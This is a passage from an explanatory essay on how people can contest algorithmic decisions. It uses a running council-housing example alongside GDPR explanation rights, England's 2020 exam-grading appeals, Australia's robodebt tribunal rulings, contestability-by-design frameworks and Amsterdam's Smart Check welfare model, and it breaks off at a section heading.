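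This would cost money, and Huang and Grote present it as a pragmatic improvement, not a full solution. People who understand a model can also adjust their applications to suit it, which is easier for those who are already privileged. Questions are limited because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. That is a serious worry for a bank, but a council with a one-line formula could publish it and has little reason to limit questions.

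### Evidence that can reverse a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that standard explanations do not give sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. People find errors by comparing an explanation with their own sense of how such decisions should work. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have accepted someone almost identical to her. If the two deserve the same treatment, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be accepting the other person rather than rejecting her.

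Similar proofs exist for two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates whether each factor pushes a prediction up or down near the person's data, and Anchors looks for a set of conditions that is enough to fix the decision there. Even if the person's intuition is correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near their data, which is true of most models.

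Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence of a data error that changes the result when corrected. Another is relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as the drafts and version history of a student flagged for cheating.

They also count disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 7 of 10 such models reject a borrower and 3 accept her, at least 3 of the 10 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. So unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its own model, its decision has at least a roughly 30% chance of being wrong.

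Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three. For instance, the right to express a point of view would let the student submit the drafts. This is a generous reading, and the CJEU has not gone nearly as far on model disagreement.

The approach assumes that a decision can be right or wrong about a fact, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a student cheated. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to the decision maker's own norms, such as the view that schools should not punish students for using AI. C's complaint is a challenge to norms. No later event will show which of the three applicants was in greatest need, so disagreement between the three housing rules is not evidence that any of them is mistaken.

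### Whether an explanation can reveal a poor encoding

One can argue more generally that explanations cannot help C, because explaining a result means taking the rule as given, and C disputes the rule.

This is partly right. An explanation can show that a rule uses a factor it shouldn't or ignores one it should use. Behm was objecting to the rule itself when he objected to the personality tests, and to do that he needed to know how they had affected his own result. But the contestant also needs a separate argument about whether the factor belongs in the rule. If a law prohibits the factor, the contestant can point to the law. Unless a law requires the council to count household size, C has to argue that it should.

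Explanations also reveal much more when people pool them. Suppose each letter from the council contains only the applicant's own data and score. A, B and C compare their letters and guess that the score is a weighted sum. If *s*, *y* and *p* are the points for a grade, a year and a person, each letter gives one equation:

- A: 9*s* + *y* + *p* = 10
- B: 6*s* + 5*y* + 2*p* = 11
- C: 7*s* + 2*y* + 4*p* = 9

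The only solution is *s* = 1, *y* = 1 and *p* = 0. Together, the letters show that a year counts as much as a grade and that household size has no effect, although none of them contains a weight. A fourth letter would test the guess that the formula is a sum.

If the council also answered questions about hypothetical cases, applicants could detect other formulas. For example, if the score is severity multiplied by the number of people, C scores 28. One more grade of severity would add 4 points and one more person would add 7, but both together would add 12 instead of 11, which would show applicants that the formula multiplies the two factors.

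Pooling is harder with a complex model, or if the letters give results without scores. If A, B and C knew only that B had won, and assumed that household size did not count, they could work out that a year was worth more than 0.75 of a grade but not how much more. Privacy law can also make pooling harder. The Austrian expert's list of scores would have let CK try a similar comparison, but under the CJEU's ruling a court or authority would first have to weigh the other customers' interests. Applicants who choose to share their own letters avoid that problem.

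Even a perfect reconstruction gives C only the rule, not the reasons for it. The council may have decided, after some thought, that a year of waiting is as bad as an extra grade of severity. Or a programmer may have added two columns because that was easiest. The letters would look the same either way, but in the first case C has to answer the council's reasons, and in the second C can point out that the council never made the choice. C also cannot tell whether the council considered household size and rejected it or never thought of it.

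A right to reasons would help, though a council can invent reasons after someone complains. Minutes from the meeting where it chose the rule would be better evidence.

### The three questions

Explanation rights only require an organisation to provide information, so a contestant cannot use them to object to the encoding. The GDPR connects that information to a right to contest, but the right covers the decision rather than the formula behind it. C can use an explanation to prepare an objection to the formula but must raise that objection elsewhere.

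Usually, C can learn enough to correct the file and, under the French code, can also learn the scoring rule's weights. Under the other laws, C may have to rely on a counterfactual or compare letters with other applicants. None of the four laws clearly requires the council to explain why it chose its rule or how C would have fared under another one.

The official who answers a request for an explanation probably did not write the formula and has no power to change it in response to an objection. A data protection authority or a court can order fuller disclosure, but that may take a long time. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a proper explanation. More than five years later, the CJEU was still ruling on what the company had to tell her, and the court was not asked whether its scoring was fair.

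## Appeals against individual decisions

Once C has the council's explanation, C can ask for a review of the decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how this works in Australian administrative law and proposes that law as a guide for appeals against algorithms. A person needs standing, which usually means that the decision affected them. They can ask for a statement of reasons, which sets out the important facts, the evidence for them and the grounds for the decision. The agency that made the decision usually reviews it first, and an outside tribunal may review it after that. Both the agency and the tribunal look at the facts, the law and the agency's policy, and either can replace the decision. A court can only consider whether the agency acted lawfully. If the agency did not, the court can order it to decide again.

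B could use a dated application form to prove a mistake about waiting time, and the reviewing officer would correct the score. Nobody disputes that C's household has four people, but the formula leaves out household size, and the officer cannot change the formula.

### The argument that appeals cannot change a rule

If an algorithm did what its designers programmed it to do, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can contest the result, as Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, points out. The argument that follows from this has three premises:

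1. The reviewer must apply the same rule as the original decision maker.
2. The remedy covers only the person who appealed.
3. The institution can give way in single cases and keep the rule.

The conclusion is that the rule stays in place no matter how many people appeal or win. If reviewers must apply the rule, C loses and the other premises are unnecessary. Those premises matter when a reviewer finds fault with the rule, because they explain how it could remain after a successful appeal.

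### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. It promised students the grades they would most likely have achieved, and someone had to encode that principle. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had schools submit a grade for each student in each subject and rank the students within each grade. The exam boards, which award the qualifications, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model that Ofqual had developed. Ofqual's guidance, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level*, describes the main steps:

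1. For each subject at each school, the board worked out what share of students had achieved each grade in recent years. For A levels, which students usually take at 18, it used 2017 to 2019.
2. It moved this distribution up or down if the 2020 students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors.
3. It laid the school's ranking over the distribution and read off each student's grade.

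If the distribution allowed a class two A grades, the top two students in the ranking got them, even if the teacher had recommended five. The model gave more weight to the teacher's grades in small classes, on a sliding scale, because their results vary more from year to year. Students in small classes were therefore more likely to keep the grade their teacher had recommended.

Ofqual relaxed its position on appeals over the summer. At first it planned to allow no appeals about the operation or outcome of the model, according to Mondaq's *Coronavirus exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*. But it had also promised to consider appeals from schools whose intake had changed significantly. On A-level results day, 13 August, Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) set out the grounds on which a school could appeal. Students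 could not appeal on their own behalf.

| Complaint | Could the school appeal? |
|---|---|
| The school submitted the wrong grade or rank by mistake | Yes |
| The exam board used the wrong data or reported the wrong grade | Yes |
| The school's past results were a poor guide to this year's | Yes, with evidence, such as a fire in an earlier year or a change from single-sex to mixed |
| The teacher misjudged the student | No, though a student could separately allege bias or other malpractice |
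| The model's design was unfair | No such ground |

The guidance says that schools could appeal against the "operation" of the model, but it classifies an unrepresentative past year as using the wrong data. A school could therefore ask for better data to go into the formula, but it could not argue that a student's grade should not depend on the school's past results at all. This concession was still useful because it could help the students whom the model fitted worst, such as a brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned an A. Ofqual expected such cases to be rare, and the school had to provide the evidence.

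Schools also had little time to study the model. Ofqual withheld the precise technical details until results day, partly because it might still make small changes and partly because students might work out their grades early.

Ofqual gave two reasons for refusing appeals against a teacher's ranking. One was that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge. The other was that a student who moved up would push down others, who would then need a chance to appeal. Similarly, correcting B's file in the housing example takes the home away from A. In a ranking, the remedy for one person often changes someone else's result, even though the rule stays the same.

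The government abandoned the model within days of the A-level results, after students protested. Appeals do not seem to have caused this, since schools had until 17 September to submit them. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

Appeals continued after that, and Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) gives provisional figures up to 17 November. GCSEs are exams students usually take at 16.

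| | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals received | 2,215 | 1,355 |
| Appeals upheld | 1,835 (83%) | 1,040 (77%) |
| Appeals that changed a grade | 1,755 | 995 |
| Appeals about the school's own mistake | 2,060 | 1,235 |
| Appeals about an exceptional factor, such as unrepresentative past results | 55 | 55 |

The high success rates provide little information about the model, because about 92% of the appeals concerned mistakes by schools, and by then the model could no longer lower anyone's grade below the teacher's. It is also unclear from the figures how many schools would have challenged their past results if the calculated grades had stood. Appeals changed 4,650 of roughly 6 million grades, or 0.08%.

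One appeal can help more than one person. Schools could include several students in an appeal if the same problem affected them, and the roughly 3,570 appeals involved almost 25,000 students. After the independent review, an appeal could go to a final stage. Ofqual's *Background information for appeals for GCSE, AS, A level* notes that exam boards must take the outcome of this final stage into account for "other potentially affected results" where appropriate. Only one appeal had been referred to it by November. Even the final stage considered only whether the board had followed its procedures and Ofqual's regulations, so a student could not have won by arguing that the regulations themselves were unfair.

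### Robodebt and the tribunal

Australian welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records showed only what they had earned over a longer period. The robodebt scheme estimated fortnightly income by spreading the recorded total evenly over that period. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits with no other income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government would ask her to prove that she had not.

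People who received such debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to Bill Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the tribunal began to question the legal basis for averaging in 2016, a year after the scheme's launch. Shorten was a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible for the scheme, so he had political reasons to stress this. But the inquiry also heard from Terry Carney, who had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years and repeatedly ruled that the debts were not legally enforceable. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Carney found averaging lacked "sufficient strength of evidence".

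Carney did not have to apply the department's method, because the tribunal had to follow the statute. He could compare averaging with what the statute required and reject it, so a reviewer does not always have to apply the same rule as the original decision maker.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept using the averaging method, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department treated each ruling as if it concerned only one person.

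The tribunal's structure made this easier because these rulings came from its first tier and were not made public. An appeal to the second tier would have made them public, but claimants who had won had no reason to bring one. That left the decision to the government. Carney told the inquiry that the department usually "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, yet it never appealed against a ruling that a robodebt was not legally enforceable. It could therefore lose repeatedly without creating a public precedent. The commission found that this protected the Department of Social Services, which could also have appealed, from the bad publicity that would have followed if people had known the content and number of the decisions.

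The rulings did not always reach the officials who needed them either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the Department of Human Services' internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). An internal reviewer who doesn't know that a tribunal has rejected the method will probably keep upholding debts based on it.

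The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints a passage in which she named the tribunal, the ombudsman and two other bodies as checks that had failed to hinder the scheme. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government accepted that such checks should have stopped robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

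### When an appeal can reach the rule

Robodebt is strong evidence that an institution can concede individual cases while keeping its rule, but it was an extreme case, and the outcome depended partly on secrecy. If the second tier had published a ruling against averaging, every later claimant could have cited it. Officials would have found it much harder to keep using averaging, even if the ruling did not strictly bind them.

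Claimants and their lawyers sometimes try to bring this about with a test case, an individual dispute chosen because it raises a question common to many others. An institution can often avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt before the hearing, which leaves the claimant with nothing to dispute. Cancelling one debt is cheap, but if hundreds of people bring the same case, conceding them all may cost more than changing the method.

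C would have a harder time than the robodebt claimants, even with a published precedent and a good lawyer. Carney could reject averaging because it conflicted with a statute. Severity plus years does not conflict with "Homes go to those in greatest need", so a tribunal that compared the rule with the principle would find nothing to correct. Reviewers can overrule an encoding that conflicts with a higher rule. When several encodings are defensible and there is no higher rule for choosing between them, a reviewer has to apply the one the council adopted. The argument against appeals therefore holds for disputes like C's, but not for disputes over unlawful rules.

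Some reviewers have discretion to make an exception, as with individual lung patients, but an exception for C would not help the next family of four.

Appeals can also influence a rule when many of them raise the same complaint. If 60 of the council's next 100 appeals were about the formula ignoring household size, the housing committee might reconsider it, even if the reviewing officer had dismissed all 60. But someone would have to count the complaints by subject and tell the committee. An appeal form that asks only about factual errors would hide the pattern, because applicants like C would either leave out their real complaint or not appeal at all.

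Even a careful count would miss the many people who never appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which 230 had appealed against a platform's decision to remove their content and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 didn't know how to appeal or expected no reply. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may also miss a problem that shows up only across many files, such as bias against a group. Lyons and colleagues suggest audits to find such problems, and point out that Australia's ombudsman can investigate them. Robodebt suggests that an ombudsman can also miss systemic problems or fail to stop them.

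### What people want from a review

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report that job seekers value appeals for reasons beyond correcting errors. They showed each of 1,919 people in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied at random in six ways, including how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, so the researchers could estimate separately how much each feature affected the choice.

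| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those the AI lets through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
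| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that the value of an appeal changed little across the range of error rates. The change stayed within the 5 points they had decided in advance to count as negligible, and even within a stricter limit of 3 points. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should want them more when errors are common. Wang and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake.

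There are other possible explanations. The descriptions did not mention how well the human review worked, so some participants may have doubted that it would catch many errors. Every system also wrongly rejected at least 10% of qualified applicants, so it is unclear whether people would want the option to appeal if a system were nearly perfect. Participants were only choosing between two descriptions on a screen, and might choose differently if they had lost a job.

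Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a decision fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change anything. If this is right, a council might win acceptance for its formula by offering a review that cannot alter it, which should worry anyone who wants appeals to improve rules. The participants also valued a review of their own rejection more than twice as much as an audit, although only the audit examines the system as a whole.

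Interviews also suggest that people focus on their own case. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The scenario came from a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed, which estimates the likelihood that a reported address is an illegal holiday rental. Participants read a mock letter that accused them of illegal renting, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

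They all first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. A list of factors with numerical weights did not satisfy them, because they wanted to know which regulation they had broken and what they could do about it. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined being accused without having rented out their home at all, because it is hard to prove that you haven't. Many objected to having to prove their innocence, and the general view was that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job.

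Participants thought it more realistic to challenge the system as a group, which could compare cases and look for repeated errors. Most of those who wanted to dispute the weights or the choice of factors had experience with AI fairness. Nine of the 21 participants had a background in computer science or engineering, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the general public would probably be even less likely to raise such points. A council that relied on individual appeals might therefore not discover a badly chosen weight for a long time.

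Landlords are also better placed to appeal than most people who need housing. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people deal with being refused housing assistance in cities in the northeastern United States and in rural South India. No algorithms were involved. They interviewed 44 people, including applicants, programme staff, and lawyers, social workers and others who help applicants.

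Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, the researchers' summary, reports that applicants needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but that an explanation alone was not enough. Some were afraid to complain or had no access to legal knowledge. Others could not make their case in a way that convinced officials, and in India officials might ignore them. It helped to have someone who stayed with them through the process, calmed their fears, helped write the appeal and pressed officials to answer. Many American applicants did not know whom to call for this help, while in rural India charity workers went door to door.

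This is a serious problem for a rule meant to identify those in greatest need. The people with the least time and security may have the strongest claims but be the least likely to appeal, so a process that looks open to everyone could favour applicants who are coping better. Karusala and colleagues also found procedures that made some appeals unnecessary. In the US, for example, applicants had the right to explain their circumstances before officials refused them over a criminal record. A council could similarly ask applicants to check their files before it ranks them, which would take much less effort than an appeal.

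### The case for appeals

Appeals are nevertheless a good way to correct mistakes, and they can be quick. By mid-November 2020, about three months after results came out, the exam boards had initially reviewed practically every appeal, and three-quarters of the appeals had changed a grade. By comparison, CK's court case over her credit score took years. Earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

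Appeals also work without agreement about fairness. A and B can disagree about how much a year of waiting should count and still agree that B's file should show five years instead of three. If the council had to settle the weight before correcting the file, B would lose the home in the meantime because of a typing error. A narrow appeal also limits how much one applicant can affect the others. A might lose the home when the officer corrects B's file, but only because A was never entitled to it under the rule.

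None of this requires the reviewer to have the power to change the formula. Lacking that power may even help, because an officer who could adjust the weights for a sympathetic applicant could also do so to favor a friend.

### The three questions

The exam appeals and the robodebt tribunal differed on whether a person appealing could object to the encoding, but neither gave the reviewer control of the rule.

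| | Exam appeals | Robodebt tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| May a contestant object to the encoding? | Only by showing that past results were a poor guide for one school | Yes, by arguing that averaging was unlawful |
| Can they learn enough to object? | Not in detail before results day | They could ask for reasons in their own case, but earlier rulings were not public |
| Can the reviewer change the rule? | No | No, the tribunal could only decide the individual debt |

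The robodebt inquiry recommended changes that would make rulings harder to ignore, including one system to find tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to the department's attention, and another to publish decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. A department would still decide whether to change its method, but its losses would be public. The housing council could adopt a simpler version by requiring its reviewing officer to report complaints about the formula, including those the officer has to reject, to the committee that wrote it.

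## Building opportunities to object into the design of a system

The council has already ranked people with the disputed formula by the time the reviewing officer passes a complaint to the housing committee. The committee could instead hear from A, B and C while it is still choosing a formula. Designers decide which data represent a person and how a model treats them. In a 2019 paper on human intervention in automated decisions, Marco Almada argued that affected people should be able to dispute those choices during development, as well as the decisions that follow. One way to do this is participatory design, in which the people who will live with a technology help to develop it. Researchers call the general approach contestability by design.

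In 2022 Kars Alfrink and colleagues, whose broad definition of contestability Huang and Grote reject, developed a framework for making AI systems contestable. They searched papers from 2016 to 2021 for practical ideas and sorted them into five features for a system and six practices for its developers. They acknowledge that their sample was small and that many of the papers did not draw on tested interventions. The framework is a useful checklist, but it does not show that these features and practices work.

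### What the five features can change

Built-in safeguards limit what a system can do on its own. One safeguard is a second system, outside the organisation's control, that checks each decision and refers disagreements to a person. If the second system used the council's own formula, it would catch calculation errors, such as adding the wrong column. If it multiplied severity by household size instead, it would also show when the choice of formula had decided who got the home, though the person reviewing the disagreement would still be deciding only that case. Another safeguard is a fixed constraint. For example, a rule that nobody with a severity of 9 may rank below somebody with a 6 would give the home to A instead of B. Such a constraint is also an encoding choice, so whoever writes it is writing part of the allocation rule.

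Interactive controls let someone correct or override a decision, or add context to the data behind it. They mostly serve officials, and they change results, but they can also change the rule by accident if the system learns from corrections. If housing officers kept overriding the ranking in favour of large families, a learning system would start to favour them too, although no committee had decided that it should.

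The framework's explanations cover both how the system reached a decision and why the organisation considers it good. They would give C the council's reasons for its encoding, which most explanation laws do not provide, but they would not change the encoding.

Intervention requests are a form of appeal. Alfrink and colleagues want the reviewer to have real authority over the result and to exchange arguments with the person affected. They also want groups to be able to make requests together. But if the reviewer could change only individual results, even a joint request from every large family on the waiting list would not change the rule.

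Tools for scrutiny are mainly documents that let outsiders trace an aim through the requirements and the specification to the code. In the housing case, they would show where "greatest need" became severity plus years, and whether a committee or a programmer made that choice. Of the five features, this one helps C most in objecting to the encoding, but it only supplies information.

### What the six practices can change

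| Practice | What it involves | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before development | Assessing likely harms and settling who may contest what | The encoding, if the developers make it contestable |
| Agonistic development | Arguing with affected people about different ways to model the same facts | The encoding |
| Quality assurance during development | Collecting feedback before launch and leaving time to act on it | The encoding |
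| Quality assurance after launch | Monitoring results and using appeals as feedback | Results, and the encoding if someone acts on the pattern |
| Risk mitigation | Teaching people how the system works and where it fails | Neither directly |
| Third-party oversight | Letting public agencies or campaign groups inspect the system | Whatever their legal powers allow |

"Agonistic" comes from agonism, a political theory that treats conflict as a normal part of democracy. In agonistic practice, developers and affected people keep arguing over the values in a system and treat any settlement as provisional. A single consultation is not enough, and Alfrink and colleagues warn that it may be only "participation theater". They continued this work in 2023 with a speculative design for camera cars, an example of public AI that is open to dispute. On this view, a public AI system is partly an arena where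 residents can argue about what the city should measure and why.

People need usable information to take part in such an argument. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) call transparency meaningful when it is technically possible to produce, connects with people's lives and lets them act. They draw on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where the audience can use it. A council that published thousands of lines of code would give most applicants only nominal transparency.

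In one of their examples, affected people benefited without the organisation's help. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave workers no way to share information about the people who commissioned the work. A separate site called Turkopticon exposed bad behaviour by those people, and workers used it to act together to seek better jobs. Housing applicants who compare their letters are doing something similar on a small scale.

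### Changing the weights by computer

Most of the framework depends on people talking to each other. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) propose that software could handle part of those conversations. They list four requirements: the system must be able to explain itself, the contestant must have grounds for the challenge, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to correct whatever the contestant successfully challenges.

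For example, a bank might lend only to people in continuous employment and treat any career break as an interruption. A rejected applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal, to the step that counted the leave as an interruption, or to the bank's general policy. Only the last two objections require an explanation of the decision. If an objection succeeded, the bank could add an exception for parental leave, which would also help later applicants.

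In a position paper, Leofante and colleagues recommend computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that support or attack one another. They expect a complete system to take considerable engineering. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, develop one part of such a system, a method for finding weights that produce a desired conclusion.

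In their version, each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly one believes it before considering the others. Each link between arguments has a weight from 0 to 1 that measures how relevant one argument is to the next. A formula combines these into a final strength for the argument in dispute.

Suppose the disputed argument is "C should get the home", with a base score of 0.5. One argument supports it: "The home would help four people", with a score of 0.8 and a link weight of 0.25. Another attacks it: "C has waited only two years", with a score of 0.6 and a link weight of 1. One of the standard formulas then works as follows:

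1. Multiply each argument's score by the weight of its link. The support comes to 0.2 and the attack to 0.6.
2. Subtract the attack from the support, which gives −0.4.
3. Because the answer is negative, move the base score that fraction of the way towards 0. (A positive answer would move it towards 1.) Four-tenths of the distance from 0.5 to 0 is 0.2, so the final strength is 0.3.

With these scores, the calculation reduces to 0.5 + 0.4*s* − 0.3*a*, where *s* is the weight on the support and *a* is the weight on the attack.

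C wants a strength of 0.6. The algorithm of Yin and colleagues changes each weight slightly and measures how much the strength moves. Here the effect is 0.4 for *s* and −0.3 for *a*. The algorithm then adjusts both weights in proportion to their effects and repeats the process until the strength is close enough to the target. If each round adds 0.04 to *s* and subtracts 0.03 from *a*, the strength rises by 0.025 per round and reaches 0.6 after 12 rounds.

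| | Weight on household size | Weight on waiting | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's weights | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The algorithm's answer | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Household size counts in full | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Waiting does not count | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last three rows suit C equally well. The algorithm reaches the first of them because of where it starts and how it moves, which does not make 0.73 and 0.64 a better reading of "greatest need" than the others. B could run the same algorithm with a target of 0.2 and get weights of 0 and 1. The method finds weights that suit whoever chooses the target, but it gives no reason to think those weights are right.

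C can still use it to work out what to argue about. Yin and colleagues prove that, for the usual formulas, changing the weights can produce any strength between a minimum and a maximum, and they show how to calculate both. In this example the range is 0.2 to 0.9. If the council had left out the argument about household size, the maximum would be 0.5, and C would know that no change of weights could reach 0.6 and that the missing argument had to be added. The method also separates two complaints that are easy to confuse, since correcting a fact changes a base score and disputing its importance changes a weight.

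Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated networks, including sets of 100 at each size from 10 to 100 arguments. It found suitable weights for all of these, in less than 1.5 seconds on average. The target strength was always halfway between the lowest and highest attainable, so a solution always existed. None of the tests involved people with real objections.

The paper's running example is a film recommender that rates a film 0.827 for a user who would rate it 0.3. The recommender can change that user's weights without affecting anyone else's recommendations. A council cannot change the weights for C alone, because it has to apply one set of weights to the whole waiting list.

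### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed many of the framework's practices when it built Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Under the existing process, a caseworker decided whether an application looked suspicious enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of those investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of errors.

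The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, describes a process in which one employee checks the flag, another investigates and a third makes the final decision on the application.

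The city wanted the model to treat groups fairly and had to encode that principle too. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model on several possible measures of fairness. "Blameless" here means that the application did not warrant investigation.

| Measure that should be equal across groups | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
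|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants whom it flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model appeared to disadvantage non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. City officials chose the second measure because they thought needless investigations do harm and each group should bear an equal share of it. They considered the fourth too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. Someone could reasonably defend the fourth by arguing that a flag should be equally likely to be a mistake for either group.

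The third measure also has a strong claim. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data were blameless, compared with about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had equalised its chosen measure at exactly 15%, the model would still have flagged about 28% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch ones. A blameless migrant might not call that an equal burden. (The 53% and 40% are themselves doubtful, because the city's labels came from past investigations and may reflect caseworkers' biases.)

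### What the welfare recipients objected to

The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. Staff explained the data, the model's parameters, the bias analysis and the effect on caseworkers' work. After two more meetings, the Participation Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

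Its objections, as openresearch.amsterdam summarises them, were that treating facts such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. The Participation Council had changed some of the measures in the encoding, but it had not persuaded the city to give up using such a model altogether, and the city carried on with the project.

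### The bias before and after correction

The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. On its chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

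To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among applications that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among those that had not. This almost closed the gap in wrong flags between the two groups. They did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

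The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports treats this kind of trade-off as mathematically certain when groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation. That is too strong a claim about any one correction, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. But for such groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise all four measures in the table. If the same share of each group is wrongly flagged, blameless people are more likely to be flagged in the group with a smaller proportion of them.

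Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city for nearly two years, also pointed out that even if the correction worked for migrants as a whole, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

The city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had wanted. More than half of the cases in its training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but might not have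 removed the bias.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method in the pilot, with fewer wrong flags, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports and Pulitzer Center, however, report no real improvement in finding errors. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. With so few applications, chance might also explain part of the reversal.

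In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The accounts agree that he did so because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed with his decision the following April.

openresearch.amsterdam gives the Participation Council some of the credit for this. The timing suggests a smaller role, since the city continued for some 20 months after receiving its advice and stopped only after seeing the results of the pilot. De Zwart had also recommended stopping earlier that November. The Participation Council had warned of discrimination well before the city measured it, but the measurements seem to have carried more weight.

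After Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a choice. Their rule is harder to contest than the model because nobody has written it down. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the finding of bias and said the members had always considered the old process discriminatory.

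### Criticisms of participatory design

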